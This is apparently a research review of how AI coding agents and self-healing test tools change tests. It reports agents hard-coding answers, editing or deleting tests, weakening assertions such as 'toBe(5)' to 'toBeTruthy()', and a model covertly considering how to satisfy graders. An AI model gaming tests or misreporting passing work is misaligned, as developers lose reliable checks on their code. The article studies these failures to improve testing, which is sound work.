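Gemini made the single edit after its first test run failed. It changed the script because it thought the script handled input and output wrongly, and it also removed the time limit. Its solution turned out to be correct and passed the original script too. The five deletions came after the tests had passed, so they didn't help the agent pass. Gabor and colleagues think the agent had learned in training to tidy up its own test files. That would be a nuisance in a real project, where the next developer needs those tests.

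In the 136 runs in the second row, an agent failed to solve the problem and could have edited a test in the same folder, but still handed in an honest attempt. So being stuck doesn't reliably lead an agent to rewrite the test. However, Gabor and colleagues allowed only ten minutes per problem, and think agents might have cheated more if they'd had longer to realise they were stuck.

Agents sometimes tamper with tests even when an honest solution exists. Zhong and colleagues ran agents on the original, solvable tasks from both collections, with the tests open to editing. They used language models to look for cheating among the runs that passed, including 2,300 from SWE-bench, and then read some of the flagged runs. Most of the runs they read were real cheating, including edited tests, but they don't report how common it was. Agents rarely edited tests in *EvilGenie*, perhaps as much because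 the problems were short and self-contained as because agents could solve them. GPT-5 also cheated little on the contest problems in *ImpossibleBench* that had no honest solution.

The other nine problems had defective tests, which either accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers to test cases in four of these problems, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. None edited the tests. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference from the 145 clear problems is large. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but different from its own than one that is plainly wrong. This might explain why GPT-5 cheated on these problems but hardly at all on the impossible contest problems.

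Gabor and colleagues later tested more models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a common set of tools and found no significant overall trend in cheating over time. Anthropic's reasoning models did cheat less with each generation, but they also solved more of the problems, so the researchers can't rule out that the cheating has just moved to harder tasks.

Two other measurements cover tasks that are closer to office work. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents realistic multi-step tasks that can be solved honestly or by a shortcut. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on longer research and software tasks. Neither figure is a rate of test editing.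 The exploits in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, for instance, include skipping a verification step, guessing an answer from nearby data, and tampering with the functions that score the result.

Thaman says that *ImpossibleBench* measures what models are capable of faking, while the newer benchmark measures their inclination to exploit when they don't need to. This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified. An agent in *ImpossibleBench* could also stop and report the problem, as its instructions required, so the *ImpossibleBench* rates reflect inclination as well as ability.

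### High scores without any editing

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a program can fall short of its specification while passing the tests that the agent sees. Agents built 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests combined those features in ways that the specification already required. The measure is a simple difference:

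*gap* = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece worked alone, and the program passed all the visible tests. It passed only 35% of the hidden ones because the pieces didn't share the information they needed when a query combined them.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they say the database agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and unfinished or disconnected work was much more common. The gap therefore measures how misleading the visible score is, and treating it as a cheating rate would greatly exaggerate the cheating.

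One of the rare exploits shows how a selection process can favour cheating. For a C compiler task, Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so the table replaced the compiler.

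Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More thorough visible tests narrowed the gap in some cases but not others. Adding tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 to 9 points but widened the compiler gap by 25 points.

### Estimating the rate in daily work

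A rate on impossible tasks would match the rate in daily use only if every daily task were impossible. Otherwise, the overall rate depends on three quantities:

*overall rate* = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Here, *p* is the share of tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, *c* is the tampering rate on those tasks, and *q* is the rate on all others. Suppose an agent tampers with tests on half of the impossible tasks and 1% of the rest. If one task in a hundred is impossible, the overall rate is about 1.5%. If one in five is impossible, it is about 10.8%, even though the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task.

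*ImpossibleBench* estimates *c* under particular conditions, and benchmarks such as *EvilGenie* come closer to estimating *q*. Neither estimates *p*. Biyani and Dvijotham found 22 real conflicts between tests and intended behaviour by searching 2026 reports and code changes on GitHub. These conflicts arise without anyone planting them, but a search for known errors can't measure how common they are.

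In automated test repair, *p* could be high. If the program is at fault and an agent may edit only the test, the agent has no honest way to make the test pass. It should leave the test failing and report the problem in the program. Eight of the 37 repairs in the ReAssert case studies concerned failures where the program was at fault, and bugs in the program caused almost two thirds of the failures in the industrial test logs described earlier. A company that sends every failing test to such an agent may often be giving it an impossible task.

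But the value of *c* from *ImpossibleBench* doesn't carry over directly. The tests there were wrong and the instructions forbade editing them, whereas the checkout test is right and the repair agent is allowed to change it. That permission probably makes an edit more likely, but an agent that reads the pricing rule has less reason to doubt the 90 than the agents in *ImpossibleBench* had to doubt their altered tests. The existing rates don't show which effect is stronger.

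Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being graded. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 occasionally considers how to satisfy a grader in ways that go against what the user wants. Researchers detected this mainly by examining the model's internal activity, because the model almost never mentioned it in its written reasoning. It happened disproportionately in training environments with exploitable graders, and Anthropic found less awareness of graders in settings that resemble ordinary use. If awareness of a grader encourages cheating, benchmarks could overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, though Anthropic saw no significant effect on more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

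Records of real use avoid this problem but are much less precise about tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos Preview and its earlier versions, and found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. These attempts include searching for passwords the model was not supposed to use, so the figure isn't a count of edited tests. It also looks small because it is a rate per response, while a long coding task can involve hundreds of responses and a single one is enough to remove an assertion.

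Accepted contributions to shared projects are another source of data. The comparison of Java projects in *Testing with Coding Agents*, described earlier, is some evidence that agents don't routinely remove tests, but it is too limited to settle the question.

A more useful study would compare each assertion before and after an agent's edit, include the contributions that reviewers rejected, and check whether the intended behaviour had changed. In the checkout example, it would count a change from 90 to 100 as tampering only if the discount was still on offer.

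## What happens to assertions in an automated repair loop?

Benchmarks of cheating mostly record how a task ended, and give less detail about how an assertion changes from one repair to the next. In May 2026, Lee, an independent researcher, published an industrial case study that tracks some of these changes, using 126 days of reports from a prototype that tested a large business application in a browser.

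### Lee's five agents

The prototype divides the work among five agents:

1. The Explorer looks for features to test, both in the application's documentation and on its pages. In one run it found 119 features in the documentation alone.
2. The Planner turns a feature into a test scenario, or picks an existing test that covers it.
3. The Coder writes the scenario as a Playwright script.
4. The Executor runs the script.
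5. The Self-Correction agent revises the script after a failure, using tools that check locators and look up similar past failures.

The Executor and the Self-Correction agent form the repair loop described earlier. The system wrote the test scripts itself, without instructions on what to test, so an expected value in one of them could have been a language model's wrong guess from the start.

Lee collected 300 consecutive reports covering 636 executions of individual tests, of which 204 passed. In 113 reports there was no test to run, because the Coder had stopped producing usable code and the system kept retrying. Lee sorted the reports into ten "scenario families", each covering related features:

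| Scenario family | Reports | Most retries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 6 | 0 | Passed without repair |
| Basic interaction | 11 | 1 | Passed after an "assertion fix" |
| Status transitions | 11 | 1 | Passed after a timeout fix |
| Tab and refresh | 28 | 4 | Passed after locator and timing fixes |
| Advanced features | 34 | 5 | Passed with a weakened assertion |
| Detail and refresh | 40 | 6 | Passed after timeout, API and browser fixes |
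| Selection and navigation | 45 | 7 | Passed after the agent deleted a failing test |
| Tab and errors | 6 | 0 | Never passed |
| Detail and refresh (early run) | 6 | 0 | Never passed |
| Code-generation failure | 113 | 16 | Never produced a test |

Seven of the ten families ended with passing tests, a success rate of 70%. But in the advanced-features family, the agent changed `toBe(5)` to `toBeTruthy()` at the fourth repair. In the selection and navigation family, it fixed one test but repeatedly failed to fix another, which it silently deleted at the seventh retry. Lee's stricter count excludes both families, so the rate falls to 50%.

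The repair loop did worse than either percentage suggests. One of the five remaining families had passed at the first attempt, so the loop produced only four acceptable repairs. We can learn little about repair from the three families that never passed, since two have no recorded retries and the third never had a test. That leaves six families in which the agent had a working script to repair. All six ended in a pass, but in two of them the agent achieved it by loosening or removing a check.

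One of the four acceptable repairs, in the basic-interaction family, is also uncertain because Lee lists it as an "assertion fix" without describing the edit. If that edit also weakened the check, the strict rate would be 40%.

The deleted test had been failing because of pop-ups, invisible elements and trouble returning to the right page. These problems with the environment or the route through the application gave the agent no reason to doubt what the test was checking.

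Both harmful edits came late, but a retry limit cuts off late repairs whether they are good or bad. Lee proposes a limit of six or seven retries. A limit of six would have prevented the deletion and kept all the acceptable repairs, but the weakened assertion would have remained. A limit of three would have prevented both harmful edits, but it would also have lost apparently genuine fixes for two families, which needed four and six retries. A limit does save time when the loop is stuck. Lee also wants a person to approve any change to an assertion.

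This is a small study of one system, and Lee doesn't name the language model behind it. Lee classified the reports without a second person to check the labels, and the raw logs are confidential. With only ten families, a different verdict on one would change the success rate by ten percentage points. The abstract gives an average of 4.4 repairs before a family passed, but the results table gives 3.4, which is correct because the seven passing families had 24 retries in total.

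Lee also writes that the change to `toBeTruthy()` masked "the underlying defect", but doesn't identify a defect in the application. The 5 in the original assertion may have been wrong, but the repair was still poor because the new assertion would accept almost any number. The case study is good evidence that repair loops can damage assertions, but it can't show how often they do.

### What a failure message does to an assertion

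Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) measured this damage on a larger scale in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*. They took 500 tests from 38 open-source Java projects, removed one human-written assertion from each, and had language models write a replacement. With direct prompting, the model gets one attempt. ChatAssert, an existing tool, runs the model's assertion against the program and, if it fails, sends the failure message back to the model and asks for a fix.

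In one of the tests, the program adds a connection to a pool, and the test should check that the pool now contains one connection. ChatAssert's model wrote three assertions in turn:

1. `assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"))`
2. `assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0)`
3. `assertNotNull(cm)`

The expected count of 1 was correct, but the pool's name should have been `poolKey` instead of `"default"`. The model first loosened the check on the count and then removed it. Its final assertion passes as long as the object that manages the connections exists, even if the pool is empty.

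To measure the strength of an assertion, Li and colleagues used mutation testing, which plants small faults in the program and counts how many make the test fail. For each test they calculated:

*strength* = faults caught with the model's assertion / faults caught with the human's assertion

An assertion that is always true still gets an average score of about 40%, because some of the planted faults make the test fail before it reaches the assertion.

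| | Qwen3-Coder-30B, direct | Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | GPT-5-mini, direct | GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 55.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |
| Strength on tests that passed with every method | 92.8% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| Strength on all measurable tests, counting failures as zero | 50.8% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

More tests passed with ChatAssert, but on the tests that passed with every method, its assertions were weaker, scoring about five points lower than directly prompted ones. An assertion that checks nothing already scores around 40%, so those five points are roughly a tenth of what the directly prompted assertions added above that baseline.

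ChatAssert does better in the last row because a weak assertion that passes catches more faults than a test that someone has to throw away. Accepting a weak assertion can be reasonable when a model is writing new tests. It is less so when an agent repairs an existing test, because the human's assertion is already there and scores 100% by definition. If the test fails only because a button has a new name, correcting the locator fixes the test without weakening the assertion.

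Li and colleagues also found that assertions that first passed in later rounds tended to be weaker, which is consistent with the late edits in Lee's study. This may be partly because harder tests need more rounds. ChatAssert also uses different prompts and tools from direct prompting, so the repair rounds may not account for all of the five-point loss.

Their own method, DCAware, gives the model values from the running program before it writes an assertion. The model lists the values it needs, a debugger reads them, and the model then writes one assertion, with no repair afterwards. This produced a passing test in 80.8% of cases with Qwen3-Coder-30B and 88.2% with GPT-5-mini, and the assertions were slightly stronger than those from direct prompting. In the connection example, DCAware found the right pool name on the first attempt. But it also assumes the program's current behaviour is correct,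 and Li and colleagues leave programs with hidden faults to future work.

### Repairing a test or starting again

Money spent on feedback could pay for fresh attempts instead. For the 500 tests, ChatAssert cost $3.13 with GPT-5-mini and direct prompting cost $0.07, so the same budget would have paid for about 45 direct attempts per test. Li and colleagues didn't compare the two methods at equal cost.

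*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on equal numbers of candidate tests, though for a different kind of test. Two small Qwen models read programming-contest problems and wrote test inputs with expected outputs. The researchers replaced the models' expected outputs with those of a program that the contest had accepted. A model therefore couldn't do better by loosening a check, and the experiment measures only how well it chose inputs.

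Strength here means the share of real, incorrect contest submissions that a set of up to three tests catches. Liang and colleagues used one group of incorrect submissions to select the tests and another to measure their strength. They also removed any test on which other accepted programs disagreed about the answer. Before this audit, the gain in strength from mechanically altering the model's inputs to get more tests looked 9 to 15 points larger than it really was.

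After the audit, Liang and colleagues compared two ways of generating nine candidate tests. One took the model's first three tests and added six mechanical variations of their inputs. The other asked the model for three tests on three separate occasions. The repeated requests caught between 6.0 and 18.8 percentage points more of the faulty programs, but they took three model calls instead of one, so the two methods were matched on number of candidates and not on computation. The mechanical variations were made without using the results of earlier tests, so this comparison doesn't show whether feedback helps.

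Liang and colleagues ran a three-round loop. After each round, the model received its earlier inputs, the ID numbers of the faulty programs each input had caught, and the ID numbers of those still uncaught. It received no source code or error messages. Compared with fresh requests for the same number of candidates, the loop caught a share of faulty programs that was 6.1 percentage points lower with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 2.7 points higher with Qwen3.5-9B.

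Most of the change seems to come from the multi-round format, or from the rough sense of progress that the totals give, rather than from the newer model making better use of the feedback. Liang and colleagues also tested a placebo that kept the same layout and similar totals but scrambled which input had caught which program. It changed the results by −6.2 and +3.2 points, almost exactly as the real feedback had. On 138 further tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points with one model and 0.3 with the other, but Liang and colleagues judged both results inconclusive.

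Feedback looks more useful in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, a study of real test repair. Three models tried to repair 500 Java tests that had stopped working after a change to the program. Sending the result of a failed attempt back to the model raised the pass rate more than asking for independent attempts, and most of the gain came in the first round. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, the pass rate rose while the assertions got weaker, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't show that the repairs were good.

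The researchers did check a random sample for weakening, however, and found little. One of them and a model each judged the sampled repairs, the researcher without seeing the model's verdicts. Of the 375 repairs on which they agreed, seven (1.9%) weakened the assertion. The sample came from all 92,054 repairs in the study, apparently including ones that still failed, so the rate among passing repairs could be somewhat higher. It would still be far below the two in six from Lee's study.

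The difference in conditions probably explains much of the gap. In all 500 cases, the developers had updated the test along with the program, so a legitimate repair existed. The loop ran for at most three rounds, and the models usually saw what had changed in the program. The models produced a passing test in 18% to 31% of cases when they had only the failure log, and in 59% to 64% when they also saw the changes to the relevant files. An agent that knows why a test broke has less need to experiment with the assertion.

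None of these experiments starts with a human-written assertion and compares its strength after several repairs with its strength after the same number of fresh attempts. In a later survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues suggest a suitable method, which is to start different repair procedures from the same test and measure how many tests recover and how many get worse.

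### Copying the program's answer on purpose

YATE, a tool by Konstantinou and colleagues, changes failing assertions by design. It copies the program's values and errors into new tests, as described earlier, and reverses yes-or-no checks, so "is true" becomes "is false". If an expected error doesn't occur, YATE changes the test to require that no error occurs. If the assertion still fails, a language model gets the error log and, by default, up to three attempts to fix it.

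Copying a returned number or text into an assertion never loosens the comparison. In the connection example, YATE would have kept `assertEquals` and changed the 1 to whatever `count("default")` returned, presumably 0. The assertion would check the exact count for the wrong pool, but it would still catch more than a check that the manager exists.

Konstantinou and colleagues tested what the rules contribute by replacing them with an ordinary loop that sends failures back to the model. The share of planted faults that the tests caught fell from 41% to 32%. Some of the drop probably came from having fewer usable tests, since the researchers removed failing tests before measuring.

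A copied assertion is sound, in the sense defined earlier, only if the program's answer is correct. Running the test again can't show whether it is, because the program will return the same answer.

For new tests that only record present behaviour, known as regression tests, it is often reasonable to trust the program. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) presents a tool that makes the same assumption and leaves users to inspect failing tests if they suspect the program is wrong. Newly generated expectations are also often wrong. In Liang and colleagues' contest-problem experiments, the two models' expected outputs on one set of tasks matched those of the accepted programs only 28% and 50% of the time. When such an assertion fails, the model's expectation is a likely cause. A human-written test that passed until a recent code change deserves more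 trust.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined what happens when the program is wrong. They planted faults in 145 past code changes to three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code and revised each test until it passed and ran the changed lines, up to a limit of six turns.

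Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. A test that reveals a fault must fail on the faulty program, and tools of this kind normally discard failing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them so that they could count them. These percentages apply only to tests generated for code that already contains a fault, not to generated tests in general.

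Fault-enforcing tests cause harm when a developer fixes the fault, because the tests then fail and the developer has to work out whether the fix or the tests are wrong. After several later code changes, between 83% and 91% of these tests still passed with the fault and failed on the correct program.

Copying also works only if it happens once. YATE copies the program's output when a test is new, so the recorded value can expose a later change. A repair loop that copied the output after every failure would change the expected value from 90 to 100 when the discount broke and back to 90 when somebody fixed it. The test would match whatever the shop last charged, so it wouldn't alert anyone to the price change.

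ORION, the tool in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026), protects assertions by limiting repair to errors that stop a generated test from running, such as a syntax error or a missing import. It checks for regressions by running the same tests on the old and new versions of a program, so changing a test's logic could hide a regression.

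## What do tools that repair only locators leave intact?

A self-healing test tool repairs failing tests automatically. Some, such as Playwright's healer, can rewrite a whole test, while others can change only the locators. If the shop renames "Place order" to "Confirm order", a locator-only tool finds the element that most resembles the old button and clicks it, and the test continues to the assertion `toBe(90)`. The tool can't loosen, skip or delete that assertion, which rules out most of the weakening described so far. But it can still direct the test to the wrong button or the wrong number.

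### How a tool finds a renamed button

Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, describe an algorithm of this kind called Similo. A tool built on it would work in four steps:

1. While the test still passes, the tool stores several properties of each element the test uses, such as its type, identifier, text and position.
2. When a locator finds nothing on a later version of the page, the tool compares the stored properties with those of every visible element there.
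3. It gives each candidate a similarity score and takes the highest, often only if the score exceeds a threshold.
4. It continues the test with that element and logs the change.

The score is a weighted sum:

*score(T, C)* = Σ *wᵢ* × *similarity(Tᵢ, Cᵢ)*

Here, *T* is the old element, *C* is a candidate and *i* runs over the properties. Each similarity lies between 0 and 1. Five of Similo's 14 properties have a weight of 1.5: the tag (the element's type in the page's code), name, identifier, visible text and nearby text. The other nine have a weight of 0.5, so a perfect match scores 12. Nass and colleagues chose the weights from an earlier study and their own experience, and thought better ones probably existed.

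Six of the properties are enough to score the checkout page, with a maximum of 7. Suppose the redesigned page has three candidates: the renamed "Confirm order" button, a "Save order" button that keeps the order for later without charging anyone, and an "Edit cart" link. The difference between two labels is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer label, and their similarity is 1 minus that difference. Turning "Place order" into "Confirm order" takes seven edits, and the longer label has 13 characters, so the similarity is 0.46. The other values in the table are made up for the example.

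| Property (weight) | "Confirm order" | "Save order" | "Edit cart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (1.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifier (1.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible text (1.5) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Nearby text (1.5) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Is it a button? (0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Location (0.5) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Score** | **5.89** | **4.04** | **0.44** |

"Confirm order" scores higher, although "Save order" has the more similar label. But the result depends heavily on the identifier and the tag. If the designer also changed the identifier and made the new button a link styled as a button, the score for "Confirm order" would drop by 3 points to 2.89, and the tool would click "Save order" instead. A threshold of half the maximum, 3.5, would reject the right button and accept the wrong one.

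### How often the match is wrong

Nass and colleagues tested Similo on 598 elements from the home pages of 40 popular websites, using two versions of each page 12 to 60 months apart. It missed the right element in 72 cases (12%). The comparison method, which counted as successful if any of five conventional locators still worked, missed 146 (24%). Without a threshold, Similo returns an element whenever the page has any candidates, so it presumably returned the wrong element in those 72 cases.

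One of the misses came from AliExpress, where a "Home & Garden" link had become "Home". In a simplified calculation with four equally weighted properties, the "Home Improvement" link scored 3.21 and the correct link scored 3.12, because "Home Improvement" was rated more similar to "Home & Garden" than "Home" was.

Kluge and Stocco (2025) provide the best independent measurement in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*. They looked separately at elements whose usual locators had stopped working, the ones a tool would have to repair. On the original pages, Similo picked the wrong element for about 20% of these. Few teams wait a year or more between test runs, so Kluge and Stocco also compared page versions four months apart. There, Similo was wrong for 86 of 2,012 elements, or about 4%. A version with tuned weights was wrong for 24, or about 1%, though it might do less well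 on sites not used to tune it.

Kluge and Stocco conclude that developers would need to repair only 4 in 100 broken locators by hand, and estimate large savings from this. The estimate leaves out the work of finding those four. Similo doesn't stop or alert the developer when a repair is wrong, so its wrong repairs look much like its right ones. A test with a wrong repair may still pass. Kluge and Stocco note that it may also fail at an arbitrary later step, which makes the cause harder to trace.

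A wrong repair is more likely when a redesign breaks several locators in one test. If each repair is correct 95.8% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that five repairs are all correct is about 81%.

Using a language model to choose the element doesn't obviously help. An earlier extension of Similo had GPT-4 pick from the ten best candidates and found 95.0% of elements by a fairly lenient measure. Kluge and Stocco reached 95.5% on almost the same set of elements by tuning weights and combining two scoring methods, with no language model. GPT-4 is old, so a current model might do better. But a model that writes locators without looking at the live page can invent them, and Lee warns that an invented locator may match the wrong element without causing an error.

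Both studies used home pages from a web archive rather than running tests, so they measured how often the algorithm picks a wrong element but not how often a test still passes with that element. *ReproBreak* (2026), a dataset of broken locators from Cypress and Playwright tests, could support a more realistic study because its script can rerun a test with the old locator, the corrected one or a proposed repair. A fair comparison would also have to check which element each repair found.

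### When the missing button is the fault

Both studies also measured accuracy only on elements that existed in both the old and new versions of a page, so there was always a correct match to find. The element a real test looks for may be gone, like the accidentally deleted button mentioned earlier.

Suppose "Confirm order" disappears from the checkout page. The best remaining candidate is "Save order", which scores 4.04 points, or 58% of the maximum. The tool clicks it, the order stays on the page, and the total still shows 90. The test passes, but customers can no longer buy anything. Without the repair, the test would have timed out and somebody would have looked into it.

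Nass and colleagues found no simple way to set a threshold for accepting a match. If it is too high, the tool rejects elements that have merely changed, and if it is too low, the tool accepts substitutes. The tool may also accept a substitute while a page is still loading, clicking something else half a second before the right button appears.

A calculation by Kluge and Stocco suggests that it is hard to use a threshold to establish that nothing on a page matches. They considered a related algorithm whose threshold correctly rejects 97% of non-matching elements. On a page with about 800 elements, the chance that it rejects all 799 wrong ones is 0.97⁷⁹⁹, which is practically zero. On average, about 24 wrong elements would get through. The calculation assumes that comparisons are random and independent, which they aren't on real pages, but even a much better threshold would let at least one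 wrong element through on many pages.

Nass and colleagues acknowledge that tests using Similo become less sensitive to faulty changes in the page. They accept this because most tests of this kind check whether a user can complete a task, not whether the page's code is correct. That is reasonable for a wrong identifier, which no customer sees, but not for the deleted button, because the test should check that a customer can complete the order.

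A locator can also go wrong without triggering any repair. Kluge and Stocco found that a locator for the button on Zoom's home page that phones the sales line would find the "Support" button in the same position four months later. Because the locator still finds an element, a tool that repairs locators only when they find nothing would leave it unchanged.

### A locator inside an assertion

The checkout test's second locator, `getByTestId('total')`, finds the number that the assertion checks. Replacing it changes which number the test checks, even though `toBe(90)` stays the same.

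Suppose a redesign removes the `total` identifier, and the same release breaks the coupon. The new page shows an estimate, "Price with coupon: 90", and further down the amount the customer will pay, 100. If the tool points the locator at the estimate, the test reads 90 and passes. The assertion still accepts only 90, so it has not been weakened under the earlier definition, but it no longer checks what customers pay.

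Similo's scoring would even favour this mistake. Visible text is one of the heavily weighted properties, at 1.5, and the text stored for the old field is "90". The estimate also shows "90", so its similarity is 1. The correct field shows "100", which is two edits away, so its similarity is 0.33. The wrong field scores a full point higher on visible text because it shows the number the test expects. If the coupon still worked, both fields would show "90" and the advantage would disappear. A tool could avoid this by ignoring the displayed value of any field whose value the test checks.

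Repairing a locator can also change the result of an assertion about whether an element exists. According to the help pages of mabl, which makes a self-healing test tool, if the tool repairs a check to use a different element that fits the search settings, an "is present" check passes and an "is not present" check fails. The company warns that this can cause false passes and false failures, and offers a "Disable auto-heal" option for such checks.

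mabl also uses assertions to check its own repairs, saving a new locator only if the whole test passes. This works if the assertion depends on the repaired step. In the example with the deleted button, the total is 90 whether the test clicks "Confirm order" or "Save order", so under this rule the tool would save the wrong button. An assertion that the shop has issued an order number would have caught the mistake.

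### What the makers document

Four other makers describe different limits on what their tools change, and the table relies on their descriptions rather than independent tests. Its sources are EPAM's *Healenium Self-healing test automation tool for web*, Cypress' *AI Test Generation*, UiPath's *Governance* and TestGrid's *Keep Tests Stable at Runtime With a Self-Healing Agent*, along with related documentation for the first three.

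| Tool | What it may change | What it records | How a team can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healenium | Locators that find nothing | Old and new locator, score, screenshot | Minimum score; off switches for a whole run or a single locator |
| Cypress `cy.prompt` | The code for a step whose element has changed | A "Self-healed" tag; the old and new elements | Save the generated code and run that instead |
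| UiPath Healing Agent | Locators, waiting times, pop-ups that block an element | Suggested fixes and debugging information | Allow suggestions but not automatic fixes; restrict by application or web address |
| TestGrid's agent | Locators, retries, order of execution | Every recovery | According to TestGrid, it stops by itself when unsure |

Healenium is an open-source add-on for Selenium, a widely used browser-testing tool. Its sample settings accept a replacement if the estimated probability that it is the right element is at least 50%. That threshold is low for a test that places orders, although a team can raise it. The documentation recommends switching off healing when a test verifies that an element is absent. Users can mark each repair as correct or incorrect in Healenium's report, and a separate plugin can write accepted locators into the test code.

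Cypress' `cy.prompt`, still in beta, turns steps in plain English into test commands. It does somewhat more than repair locators, because a step can itself be a check. Cypress' *cy.prompt()* gives examples such as "ensure that the counter shows 5", which specifies the expected value, and "verify the order confirmation page loads", which leaves the choice of what to check to the language model. When an element changes, the tool may generate new code for the step, and if the check is loosely worded, the new code may test something different. If a test should fail when a label's text changes, Cypress recommends putting the label in quotation marks so that the tool searches for that exact text.

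Cypress relies on developers to see these repairs and catch the wrong ones. In *AI self-healing in Cypress*, Shehane (2025), writing for the company, argues that a renamed button doesn't change the intent of a test, and that developers can see in the log how the tool resolved each step. Bahmutov, who built a version of the command himself, replies in *Test Auto-healing Is A Red Flag* that nobody reads the logs of passing tests. He points to Cypress' own demonstration, in which the button for "Turn on dark mode" had vanished and the tool used another one instead. He gives no data on how often people read such logs, and Cypress lets teams filter a run for tests tagged as repaired. But the tag marks a step whose element has changed since the step last ran. If the tool picks the wrong button on Monday and finds the same one on Tuesday, Tuesday's run should have no tag, so the team has essentially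 one chance to notice the mistake.

UiPath's Healing Agent can recommend a repair without applying it. This is the default, according to UiPath's *Default settings*, and an administrator has to switch on automatic repair. *Enabling Healing Agent* describes the same two settings for individual sets of tests. If the agent only makes recommendations, deleting the "Confirm order" button would still make the test fail, and a person would see "Save order" as a suggestion.

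Automatic repair carries an extra risk here because the agent can also close pop-ups. According to UiPath's *Recovery strategies*, the agent closes a pop-up from the application under test if the pop-up covers an element the test needs. A message that the shop has rejected the coupon could be such a pop-up. Administrators can restrict this behaviour, for example, to keep the agent from dismissing a security warning. UiPath also compares several recovery methods to reduce false matches but gives no error rate.

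TestGrid makes the strongest promise. It says its agent doesn't change assertions or expected results and doesn't suppress genuine defects. A tool with no access to assertions and expected results can't change them, but it can still suppress defects, as the deleted button and the misread total both show. TestGrid offers no measurements to show that its agent avoids this. Makers of similar tools are sometimes more open about the problem. Oracle's *AI-Assisted Self-Healing Robots*, which covers office automation rather than testing, has a troubleshooting entry for repairs that select a similar but incorrect element.

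Healenium lets a team turn healing on or off for each stored locator, so the shop could allow repairs to the "Place order" button and forbid them for `total`. If the total field moved, the test would fail until a person updated the locator to find the right number. The test would still need to assert that an order exists after the button is clicked, because otherwise it would pass even if healing chose "Save order" instead.

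## What limits agents that may rewrite a whole test?

Some repairs need more than a new locator. If the shop really has ended the discount, the 90 in the assertion has to change, and a tool that can't edit assertions can't change it. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* defines what a less restricted tool should do. Given a test *T* that passes on version *V* of a program and fails on the next version, *V′*, the tool should produce a new test, *T′*, that passes on *V′* and preserves the intent of *T*. Passing doesn't show that the intent was preserved, so the tool needs some other limit on what it rewrites.

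### ReAssert and the developer's approval

ReAssert, the 2009 tool for Java unit tests described earlier, had a short list of such limits. Daniel and colleagues wanted to avoid "repairs" that simply empty a test, and set four rules:

1. Change as little of the test as possible, and leave the program alone.
2. If no available change makes the test pass, leave the test as it was.
3. Let a developer inspect, modify and approve each repair.
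4. Produce code that a developer could have written by hand.

ReAssert reruns a failing test to record its values, then applies the first of seven rewrites that fits. If another assertion in the test then fails, ReAssert repeats the process, by default up to ten times.

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New expected value | `assertEquals(3.0, total)` | `assertEquals(6.0, total)` |
| Different assertion | `assertFalse(x)` | `assertTrue(x)` |
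| Inverted comparison | `assertTrue(x < y)` | `assertTrue(x >= y)` |
| Related method | `assertTrue(list.isEmpty())` | `assertEquals(5, list.size())` |
| Comparison by parts | One check that two objects are equal | A separate check for each value the objects expose |
| Traced value | A failing check in code that several tests share | A new expected value in the one test that failed |
| Expected error | A call that now throws an exception | A check that the call throws that exception |

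Most of these are contradictions as defined earlier, and none turns an exact number into a vague check. Daniel and colleagues also rejected a rewrite that dropped a test's check for an expected error, because it would remove part of the test's logic. ReAssert therefore could not make the two harmful edits that Lee found, which were loosening an assertion and deleting a test.

But an edit that hides a broken coupon by changing 90 to 100 alters one number, makes the test pass and is easy to read, so it satisfies every rule except possibly the one about approval. In one of the case studies, two tests failed because the program crashed on a missing object. ReAssert could have rewritten both tests to expect the crash, and only the developers recognised the crashes as new faults.

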